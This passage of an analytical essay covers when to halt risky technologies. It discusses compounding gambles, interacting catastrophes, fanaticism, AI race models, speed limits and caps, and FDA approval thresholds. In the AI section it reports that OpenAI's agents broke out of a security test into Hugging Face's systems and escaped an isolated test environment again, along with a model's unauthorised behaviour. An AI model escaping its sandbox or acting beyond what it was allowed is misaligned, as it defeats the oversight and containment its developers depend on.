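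The argument is much stronger when gains compound. If each success makes the world 1 percent better, every gamble multiplies the expected value by 0.999 × 1.01, or about 1.009, so it always seems right to continue. After 1,000 gambles, the average outcome is about 7,700 times the starting value. After 10,000, it is far higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 22,000. A ceiling on utility would stop the series earlier. Investors have the Kelly rule for a similar problem. The total risk could also stay small if each gamble were safer than the last. If the risk started at 0.1 percent and halved each time, even an endless series would carry a total risk of less than 0.2 percent.

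Refusing a technology may mean taking a small risk many times. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of ruin over 1,000 years is 63 percent. A technology that carried a single 1 percent risk and then removed this hazard would be safer over any period longer than about ten years. The advice to treat every risk of ruin as inevitable rules out both adopting the technology and refusing it.

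Taleb and colleagues regard natural risks as negligible because life on Earth has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. That record doesn't cover man-made hazards, and it is weaker evidence than it looks, because we could observe it only if life had survived.

They also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, while gains are "necessarily finite". But if losing the future is infinitely bad, preventing that loss must be infinitely good. A more consistent rule would be to choose the option with the lowest total probability of ruin. Suppose people face a 10 percent risk of ruin this century, and a new technology would add a risk of 1 percent but cut the existing one to 5 percent. The total would fall to about 6 percent, so under this rule they should go ahead. But the rule also means that ordinary benefits such as wealth matter only when two options are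 equally dangerous, which few people would accept when the difference in risk is very small.

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would weigh costs and benefits for small amounts of nuclear power, because accidents stay local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants. Weitzman had reached nearly the opposite view of such crops. He thought an ecological disaster unlikely because countless mutations have already occurred in nature, and crops bred for human purposes should compete badly in the wild. Weitzman and Taleb's group both take tail risks very seriously, so they disagree about biology, which no general principle about ruin will settle.

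### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Halting a technology costs income, which leaves people with less to spend on other dangers. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In their simplest example, two catastrophes would each halve consumption at a future date, and γ is 2. If society faced only one, it should be willing to give up 33 percent of its consumption to prevent it. When it faces both, preventing one is worth 40 percent of consumption, because each would do more harm to people already made poor by the other.

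Preventing either catastrophe alone is worth 40 percent of consumption, but preventing both is worth only 60 percent. Suppose each costs 35 percent of consumption to prevent. Both projects look worthwhile when judged separately. Once society has paid for one, however, preventing the other is worth only 33 percent of remaining consumption, so the best policy is to prevent one and accept the other.

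For larger numbers of catastrophes, let w be the share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a particular one, and τ the share that prevention costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

b = (1 − w)^(1 − γ) − 1 and k = (1 − τ)^(1 − γ) − 1.

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that makes

(1 + sum of all b)/(product of all (1 + k))

as large as possible. In their phrase, "benefits add, costs multiply". Suppose one catastrophe has b = 1 and k = 0.5, and two others each have b = 0.6 and k = 0.25. Preventing only the large one scores 1.33 and preventing all three scores 1.37. The best choice is to prevent the two smaller ones, which scores 1.41, even though the large one would be the right choice if society could prevent only one.

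The same formula applies to many small dangers. If preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent only 17 of them when γ = 2, and only 6 when γ = 4. A government that halted every technology whose expected harm exceeded the benefit lost by halting it could therefore halt too many. With log utility, judging each danger separately gives the right answer.

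Martin and Pindyck also tried rough numbers for seven threats. With γ = 2, society should prevent a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With γ = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Some of the inputs are little more than guesses, so these lists are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on γ. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) extends the work to deaths and finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth at least 10 percent of yearly consumption.

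Martin and Pindyck prove that the same formula also covers projects that raise the chance of good events. With γ above 1, two such projects together are therefore worth less than the sum of their separate values. This means the upside of a risky technology counts for less if a safer one would make people rich anyway.

These results apply to disasters that leave survivors. The 2015 model rules out tails fat enough to make expected utility infinite. Extinction risks interact in the opposite way, because people can go extinct only once. If two independent dangers each have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, and removing the other then raises it to 100 percent, so each safeguard makes the other more valuable. When both risks are about 1 percent, this effect is negligible, and the risks can reasonably be judged separately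 as long as the cost of preventing them is small.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Nordhaus's asteroid is an example of what philosophers call fanaticism. On a fanatical view, even the tiniest chance of a good enough outcome is better than any sure benefit. The matching view about losses is that even the tiniest chance of a bad enough outcome outweighs any sure benefit. Expected utility theory implies both views if utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor.

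One response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that no real decision needs infinite precision, so for each decision there is some probability small enough to ignore. Bradley Monton defended a similar rule in 2019 and set his own cut-off at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk such men ignored.

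A probability cut-off ignores both ruin and vast benefits when they are improbable enough. It also removes the infinity in the dismal theorem, but the result then depends on where the cut-off is set. In Pindyck's fat-tailed example, the average value of another unit of consumption is about 200 times today's if the worst 1 in 10,000 of outcomes is ignored, about 2,000 times if the worst 1 in a million is ignored, and about 90 million times with Monton's cut-off. Weitzman objected to such cut-offs in climate economics because they are arbitrary and discard the part of the distribution that may matter most.

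Whether the rule ignores a risk can also depend on how people describe it. An analyst could split a 1 percent chance of ruin into a million different accidents, each too improbable to count, and the rule would then ignore the whole 1 percent. Ranking all outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends avoids this. Repeated risks cause a similar problem. An annual risk of 1 in 20,000 adds up to about 5 percent over 1,000 years, so any cut-off should apply to the total.

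Petra Kosonen has found that people who ignore small probabilities also violate independence, a standard principle of rational choice which says that mixing two options with the same third possibility should not change which one is better. As a result, someone could lead them through a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave them worse off. Kosonen also argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't undermine the case for caring about the far future. Ignoring them often makes no difference to halting decisions, because a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is far above every cut-off mentioned here. It matters more for much less likely dangers, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth.

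### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2021 that every way of avoiding fanaticism has an unattractive consequence. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of life. The person can swap it for a ticket that is 99.9 percent as likely to pay out but offers ten times as many years, and can keep making such swaps. Each swap looks good. After 50,000 swaps, the person has traded a guaranteed year for a less than one in a billion trillion chance of an extraordinarily long life.

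Someone who thinks this series of swaps ends badly must either refuse one of them, turning down a huge gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option timidity. Jones's model with γ = 2 is timid in their sense, since no gain in consumption, however large, could justify a risk above 7.1 percent.

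Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that fanaticism is more plausible than its rejection, because people who reject it may have to let their decisions depend on distant events they can't affect. For example, if the total value of the world has a ceiling, the value of saving lives today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt.

These arguments are a serious challenge to bounded utility, but they give little practical support to fanaticism. A fanatic who takes a tiny chance of a vast benefit seriously must do the same for a tiny chance of a vast loss. For almost any new technology, people can imagine both, and nobody can estimate either probability well enough to know which is larger. Whether to halt the technology would then depend on guesses about the least likely outcomes.

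### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory that treats ruin and vast benefits differently. Under her risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a technology that brings a loss L with probability p and a gain B otherwise, the value of going ahead is

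−L + r(1 − p) × (B + L).

If r(1 − p) = 1 − p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might instead use r(q) = q², which lowers the halting threshold to 1 − √(L/(B + L)). An ordinary threshold of 1 percent falls to 0.5 percent, and one of 50 percent falls to 29 percent. A larger gain still raises the cautious person's threshold, but it stays below the ordinary one.

The table compares how four rules treat outcomes with a probability of one in a million.

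| Rule | Chance of ruin | Chance of a vast benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without limits | Full weight, and a large enough loss decides the matter | Full weight, and a large enough gain decides the matter |
| Expected utility with a ceiling and a floor | Full weight, but the loss is limited | Full weight, but the gain is limited |
| Ignoring anything below 1 in 100,000 | None | None |
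| Risk weighting with r(q) = q² | About twice full weight | One millionth of full weight |

Even when utility has a ceiling and a floor, the possible loss can be much larger than the possible gain. With Jones's figures and γ = 2, a small chance of losing a year of life matters six times as much as the same chance of unlimited wealth for that year. Buchak's theory produces a difference even when the gain and the loss are equally large, because it changes the weights given to outcomes, not their utilities.

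With r(q) = q², risk weighting also implies that people should refuse the technology with endless gains and losses, because all the possible gains together are worth only 0.75 while the losses remain infinite. Some will consider this a sensible response to the risk of ruin. But like the rules that ignore small probabilities, Buchak's theory violates independence, and it provides no reason to choose q² over a milder function. It also doesn't solve the problem for anyone who counts ruin as infinitely bad, because any positive weight on an infinite loss still outweighs every finite gain.

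## When those who decide do not bear the whole loss

A company can apply the rule for p* correctly and still take too much risk, because other people may bear most of the loss. Suppose a technology would bring society a gain of 10 if it succeeds and a loss of 990 if it causes a catastrophe. Society's halting threshold is 10/(10 + 990), or 1 percent. The company that owns it would collect the whole gain but can lose at most 90, because that is all the company is worth. The company's threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, going ahead has an expected value of 5 for the company and −40 for society.

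The disagreement gets wider as the prize grows.

| Gain | Society's threshold (loss of 990) | Company's threshold (loss of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 90 | 8% | 50% |
| 300 | 23% | 77% |

A larger gain raises both thresholds, as it should, but it also widens the gap between them. The company and society disagree about risks between 1 and 10 percent when the gain is 10, and between 23 and 77 percent when it is 300. Bank bailouts create a similar gap. Acemoglu and Lensman find that markets may adopt a dangerous technology too fast because companies ignore part of the damage.

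A company's threshold is too high only if the company bears a smaller share of the loss than it collects of the gain. If the company in the example collected only one-eleventh of the gain, its threshold would be 1 percent, the same as society's.

A company worth 90 cannot pay damages of 990, and nobody can collect damages after an extinction, so companies would have to pay for the risk in advance. If the company paid 900 times the probability of catastrophe before going ahead, a 5 percent risk would cost it 45 and turn its expected gain of 5 into an expected loss of 40, the same as society's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment of AI even when the risk is existential. Setting the payment is difficult because somebody has to estimate the probability, and the company usually knows the most about it.

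### The most optimistic actor decides

Good intentions don't solve the problem when several actors can each go ahead alone. If they all estimate the benefit honestly but some estimates are too high, whoever overrates it most makes the decision. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

Suppose all laboratories agree that an experiment has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 990. The experiment is worth doing only if the gain is above about 20. The true gain is 10, but each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of overrating it enough to go ahead. The chance that the experiment happens is 10 percent with one laboratory, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty, even though each laboratory is equally careful in all three cases.

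If the five laboratories voted and went ahead only with a majority, the chance of a mistake would be below 1 percent. Without a vote, they could bring the combined chance back to 10 percent if each adopted a standard strict enough to cut its own chance of a mistaken start to about 2 percent. If only one laboratory wants to proceed, it should also ask why the others, with similar evidence, decided not to.

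These figures assume that the laboratories make independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same flawed forecast, twenty laboratories would be no more dangerous than one. When any one actor can veto a technology, the curse makes it more likely that a good technology will be blocked. Five regulators who each independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good technology would block it 41 percent of the time.

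### Why companies may race at a loss

Competition also discourages halting, because a company that stops may lose the prize without removing the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

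The model also has a critical number of companies, above which they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but it makes the outcome safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it.

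A simple example shows what a halt achieves if a rival continues. Two companies compete for a prize that the winner receives only if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, each loses 90, whoever causes it. If both race, the risk is 15 percent and each has an even chance of winning. If one halts, the other continues more carefully and the risk falls to 12 percent. In the last column, each company that races instead adds a separate 15 percent risk.

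| Expected value to a company | Prize of 10 | Prize of 20 | Prize of 10, separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | −9.3 | −5.0 | −21.4 |
| It halts, the rival races | −10.8 | −10.8 | −13.5 |
| It races, the rival halts | −2.0 | 6.8 | −5.0 |
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Do what the rival does | Race | Halt |

With a prize of 10, both companies lose by racing, but neither would gain by stopping alone. A company that stopped would lower the risk by three percentage points, which is worth 2.7 to it, but give up a chance of winning worth about 4.3. If each could be sure that the other would halt, both would want to. With a prize above about 12, such assurances would not be enough, because a company would gain by racing after its rival had stopped. A larger prize can therefore make enforcement necessary to end the race.

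Writers disagree about whether greater danger would stop an AI race. *Strategic Preemption* finds that companies deploy at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions when the risk of catastrophe is higher. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) also finds that players develop very recklessly when they value winning much less than they fear the damage. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, describes cases in which pausing is the only stable outcome at high levels of risk, because even the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe. The last column of the table is one such case. The disagreement is about how much danger one company removes by stopping, which nobody has measured.

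### How much a common rule could change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race using the same scenario as the test of a risk ceiling described earlier. Three companies each choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must lower the total hazard before a company accepts it. The answer is

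Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The first term is N times r because a company that slows down alone removes only one Nth of the hazard that all N would remove together, but bears the full loss from its own delay. The second term is the prize it might lose to a rival. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ of 7.5 percent and π of one half, a month of delay must lower the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule delayed every company equally, none would lose ground to a rival, and a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough.

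The condition for a common rule does not depend on the prize, for the same reason that the benefit drops out of Bostrom's formula for the best time to launch. But in a race, a bigger prize makes each company less willing to wait. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times what each company would be worth without it. Doubling the prize raises the required reduction from 8.3 to about 10.8 points, which pushes research to the model's upper limit and raises the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent.

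| Situation | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule that delays AI by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

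The common rule with no deadline nearly halts capability research, letting companies use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for it. This rule is best for the companies but may not be best for society, because Gan leaves out the services customers would lose and the harm to people outside the industry.

Restraint by one company achieves much less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible promise to go slower should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, a small cutback by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if it is less. After a large cutback, the rivals slow down, but only part of the way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that secrecy makes an agreement on pace more tempting to break, because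 the longer a company can use new systems internally before rivals notice, the bigger the lead it can build.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. In the model, requiring every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power would lower the risk from 75 to 54 percent. The risk would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing harder.

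These models show that a set of motives could produce a race, so a company that keeps going may still think the risk isn't worth taking, and one that asks for regulation while it races may be sincere. The models are much weaker evidence about why real companies act as they do. Gan chooses κ so that the three companies race at exactly the assumed speed, so the result can't confirm that competition for the prize drives them. The share of risk attributed to competition also depends on the order of the calculation. Competition accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if Gan first makes each company count the full hazard it creates.

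Experiments help only a little. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that players' behaviour depends on their position in the race and on what their opponent does, but these findings came from exploratory analysis. Players who took risks also endangered only themselves, so the experiment could not test the shared loss that all of these models depend on.

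### A speed limit for a developer who knows more

A regulator may know less about the technology than one of these companies does, and may not know how far the company's interests differ from society's. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, prove in *Technology Speed Limits* that in that case an adaptive speed limit, the adjustable rule described earlier, is the best protection against the worst case. The regulator caps use of the technology at the level it would choose itself, given only its own information, and lets the company stay below the cap without penalty.

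The company with a threshold of 10 percent shows why this works. Suppose public evidence puts the risk at 0.8 percent. Society's threshold is 1 percent, so the regulator allows the technology, for an expected gain of 2. The company then runs a private test. The test has a 5 percent chance of revealing a risk of 12 percent, in which case the company stops. Otherwise, it reveals a risk of about 0.2 percent, and the company goes ahead. Society's expected gain rises to about 7.5. If the bad result had instead been a risk of 8 percent, the company would have gone ahead whatever the test revealed, and society's expected gain would have stayed at 2.

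What the company secretly knows can therefore make it more cautious than the cap requires, but never less. If a company with so little to lose chooses to hold back, society has even more reason to want it to hold back. The company can still go ahead at 8 percent under the cap, which guarantees only that society does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator controlled the technology itself.

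The proof needs several assumptions:

- Nobody can reduce the use of the technology once it has spread.
- The technology is either good or bad. Wider use always helps if it is good and always hurts if it is bad.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator.
- Compared with society, the company gives extra weight to large gains or less weight to losses. A company that collects only a small part of the benefit might hold back when society would want it to continue.

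The model also assumes a single developer. In a race, pressure from rivals may lead a company to go all the way up to the cap, regardless of what it has learned privately.

A larger expected benefit to society, by society's own estimate, justifies a higher cap, but a larger profit for the company does not. The regulator also has to keep revising the cap. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal, but by August OpenAI had paused some of its training.

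### Stopping rules for AI in 2026

The AI Futures Project proposes capping existential risk at 1 percent per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access to a company as its employees would estimate the risk of its plans in advance, and the government would enforce the cap using a weighted average of their estimates. The cap would reward companies for safer designs as well as for going slower. The group acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

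The cap applies to each company separately, so the public's total risk rises with the number of companies. Over 18 months, three companies at the limit would create a combined risk of 42 percent, and six would create 66 percent. A limit based on society's threshold would apply to the total. The AI Futures Project would also relax the cap if China sped up, so the rule loosens in response to a rival's progress rather than a larger expected benefit.

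OpenAI slowed down in August in response to events rather than estimates. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

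*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents escaped from an isolated test environment again in September, despite the improved security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second pause from September 20 to October 1. During the pause, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a new version of Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

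As with learning by doing, waiting for an incident makes sense only if the first one is survivable, as these were. OpenAI also adopted a faster rule in August. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from its monitoring system is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Some halts will be needless, but a low threshold makes sense because a halt of a few hours gives up very little benefit.

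During OpenAI's August pause, its rival Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have judged its own safeguards to be good enough, so this is weak evidence for Gan's pessimism about acting alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now calls for collective action among the leading developers and for government measures that change their incentives.

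OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, states the test for going ahead in terms of risk. It mentions "beneficial uses" as the reason for having safeguards, but the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". An internal group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The test does not allow a more valuable model to carry more risk. But it sets no number for "sufficiently" or "safe enough", so leaders who expect large benefits could accept a higher risk without openly breaking the rule.

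The prospect of a valuable product has led OpenAI to spend more on safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that the model was the first to reach the critical level for hacking ability, and the company responded with stronger safeguards for its release. The new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Jones's spending model recommends this response when money can buy safety.

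The written rules do take competition into account. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company in the two-player example reasons the same way, weighing the prize against only the part of the danger it could remove by stopping. Each developer could follow such a rule honestly and still take a risk that none of them would have chosen alone.

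## Medicine: approval thresholds and withdrawn drugs

OpenAI's rules contain no numerical threshold for "safe enough". Drug regulators do use one, but it is usually the same for every disease. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign some patients to a new drug and others to a placebo or an existing treatment. They then divide the difference between the groups' average results by the difference that chance alone would typically produce. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally counts a trial as a success only if this score is at least 1.96. If the drug does nothing, the score follows a bell curve centred on zero and has a 2.5 percent chance of reaching that threshold. The test is called "one-sided" because only results in the drug's favour count.

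This 2.5 percent is a false-positive rate, the chance that a useless drug will pass. A halting threshold concerns the chance that a drug is useless or harmful, given all the evidence. The false-positive rate also does not account for what patients lose when a regulator rejects a good drug. Only about 1 percent of people with the most advanced pancreatic cancer live five years, yet a drug for them faces the same test as a drug for mild anaemia. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, trace the convention to other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less harm.

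### Choosing the rate by the harm of each error

Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the false-positive rate that would do patients the least expected harm. They call the harm per patient of approving a useless drug with side effects c1, and the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works c2. To estimate c2 they used the severity of the disease, from a national study of the burden of disease in 2010:

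severity = (D + YLD)/(D + N).

D is the number of annual deaths from the disease and N is the number of people living with it. YLD, or years lived with disability, weights each year of illness by the health lost, from 0 for none to 1 for a loss as bad as death. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Applying the same formula to the recorded harms of medical treatment gave a c1 of 0.07.

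Running the trial also does harm. Patients who take a useless drug suffer its side effects for nothing, and if the drug works, every extra patient in the trial delays it for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each additional patient per group reduces the drug's total benefit by 0.004 percent, so a trial with 1,027 patients in each group reduces it by about 4 percent.

They then choose the number of patients and the pass mark together, assuming an even chance that the drug works. For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark is

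d/2 − ln(c2/c1)/d,

where d is the average score of a drug that works. If the two errors are equally harmful, the pass mark is halfway between 0 and d, and a more severe disease lowers it. For pancreatic cancer d is about 2.8 and c2 is about ten times c1. The pass mark falls from the usual 1.96 to about 0.6, which a useless drug would reach 27.9 percent of the time.

c1 and c2 also give a halting threshold. With c2 as the gain and c1 as the loss in the rule for p*, the regulator should approve the drug as long as the probability that it is useless is below c2/(c1 + c2).

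| Disease | Severity (c2) | Halting threshold | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 91% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 88% | 16.6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 75% | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 59% | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 42% | 1.2% |

A large forgone benefit justifies a looser test than the FDA's, and a small one justifies a stricter test. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the final version of the study, puts the optimal false-positive rate at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, a conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a good drug would be best for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of only 0.02. All 25 deadly diseases in the analysis are more severe than that.

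### How much depends on judgement

The burden data make these rates look more objective than they are. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that side effects do the same harm for every drug and, by convention, that each drug has a 50 percent chance of working. Raising that chance to 60 percent for a pancreatic cancer drug would raise the best false-positive rate from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than to fail.

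A more serious problem is that c2 counts the whole burden of the disease as lost when a regulator rejects a good drug. The drug in the model has a small effect, one-eighth of the usual variation between patients, and would be very unlikely to cure pancreatic cancer. The model's formulas would give a best rate of about 13 percent if the drug removed half the burden, and about 3.6 percent, close to the conventional rate, if it removed a tenth.

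Some of the same researchers later used more modest assumptions for cancer drugs. They gave each drug a 35 percent chance of working. A good drug would extend a late-stage patient's remaining life by 30 percent, capped at two and a half years, and a toxic, ineffective one would shorten life by two months on average. The best rate for late-stage pancreatic cancer was still 26.6 percent, so the case for a looser test doesn't depend on assuming a cure.

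They also applied the method to ten trials run by the Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, an American research group. The best false-positive rate was above 10 percent in seven of the trials and below 2.5 percent in the other three. The table shows four of the ten trials.

| Trial | Actual false-positive rate and number of patients | Best rate and number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer | 5%, 400 | 47.5%, 104 |
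| Prostate cancer that has spread and resists hormone treatment | 2.5%, 1,224 | 20.4%, 676 |
| Stage III colon cancer | 2.5%, 2,500 | 2.3%, 2,232 |
| Early-stage prostate cancer | 2.5%, 464 | 0.9%, 418 |

The two prostate trials show why a single rate for a whole disease can mislead. A man with advanced prostate cancer has much more to gain from a drug with uncertain effects than a man whose cancer was caught early.

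### What a loose test does to later drugs

These models judge one drug at a time, but a looser test could also change which drugs companies try. Suppose half of the drugs in trials work. With a false-positive rate of 27.9 percent and the very high detection rate in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, 22 percent of approved drugs would be useless. If easier approval attracted weaker candidates, so that only one in ten worked, the share would rise to 72 percent. With the usual false-positive rate of 2.5 percent and an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, the share would be 3 percent if half of the drugs worked and 22 percent if one in ten did.

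The best rate also depends on how likely the candidate drugs are to work. For brain cancer, lowering that chance from 35 to 20 percent cuts the best rate from 48 to 19 percent. A regulator who loosened the test might therefore have to tighten it again as companies responded by submitting weaker candidates.

The cancer researchers acknowledge that high rates could encourage marginal drugs. They suggest a temporary approval that expires unless later data confirm the benefit. This would help, but later data can be hard to get, because patients have little reason to risk receiving a placebo once they can get the drug from a doctor. A useless drug could also become the standard treatment against which researchers test the next one, making it easier for another poor drug to look good. And if doctors learned that a large share of approved drugs did nothing, they might stop trusting approval and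 be slow to prescribe the drugs that worked. The models include none of these problems, so their highest rates are probably too high.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) proposes more flexibility for Bayesian trials, which combine new results with a "prior", a summary of what people knew before the trial. The draft doesn't bind the agency or companies. It keeps the 2.5 percent rate as the norm for ordinary trials, but a company may use another standard in a Bayesian trial if the FDA agrees.

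One such standard is to require a high enough probability that the drug works. In the FDA's example, the drug has a 98 percent probability of being effective, and the decision is whether a 2 percent probability that it is ineffective is small enough in that case. This standard is much closer to a halting threshold than the conventional test.

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek explain that the FDA no longer insists on controlling the false-positive rate when the prior contains substantial information, though it still does when the prior contains little. They call this change "a major break from the past" and support it because the false-positive rate describes what would happen if the drug had no effect, which earlier evidence may already make unlikely.

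In principle, the draft also lets a company propose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting both the harm of approving an ineffective drug and the harm of not approving an effective one. The criterion could take into account how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. Isakov and colleagues proposed essentially the same method.

The FDA has not explained how to choose the weights. Witold Więcek noted in a blog post that the option takes up a single, generic paragraph, and doubted that anyone could confidently build a trial around it. Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, thinks the calculations are easy but that companies and the FDA would find it hard to agree on the prior and on how to weigh benefits against harms. The FDA would also have to treat different companies consistently even when its reviewers changed. Viele works for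 a consultancy that designs such trials, but the difficulty he describes counts against using them. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide provides some precedent because it combined effectiveness, safety and weight loss in a single score.

The choice of weights could greatly change the approval threshold. Under Montazerhodjat and Lo's weights for pancreatic cancer, the FDA should approve any drug with more than a 9 percent chance of working. Few regulators would accept that, and they would have good reason to question whether the drug's benefit is as large as the whole burden of the disease.

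### Natalizumab: a drug that came back

Some harms are too rare to show up clearly before approval, so regulators may have to reconsider their decision after patients start using a drug. In November 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, for multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord that can cause increasing disability. Its makers withdrew it in February 2005. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, three patients in the drug's trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually causes death or severe disability and had no known treatment. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported that two of them died.

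Researchers re-examined the other trial patients and found no more cases. In February 2006 the FDA allowed a trial to resume, and in March its advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back. Sales resumed in June, but only registered doctors could prescribe natalizumab. Patients had to enrol in a safety programme after discussing the risks, and doctors had to check them regularly for signs of infection. The FDA limited the drug mainly to people whom other treatments had not helped enough. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency acknowledged there would be more deaths.

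Natalizumab's benefits were large enough to justify its risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection. *Quantifying the Risks and Benefits of Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (Dorsey, Thompson and colleagues, 2007) measured both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Over the first two years of treatment, the average patient lost 0.001 QALYs to PML and gained 0.033, or about 12 days of healthy life, from fewer relapses and less disability.

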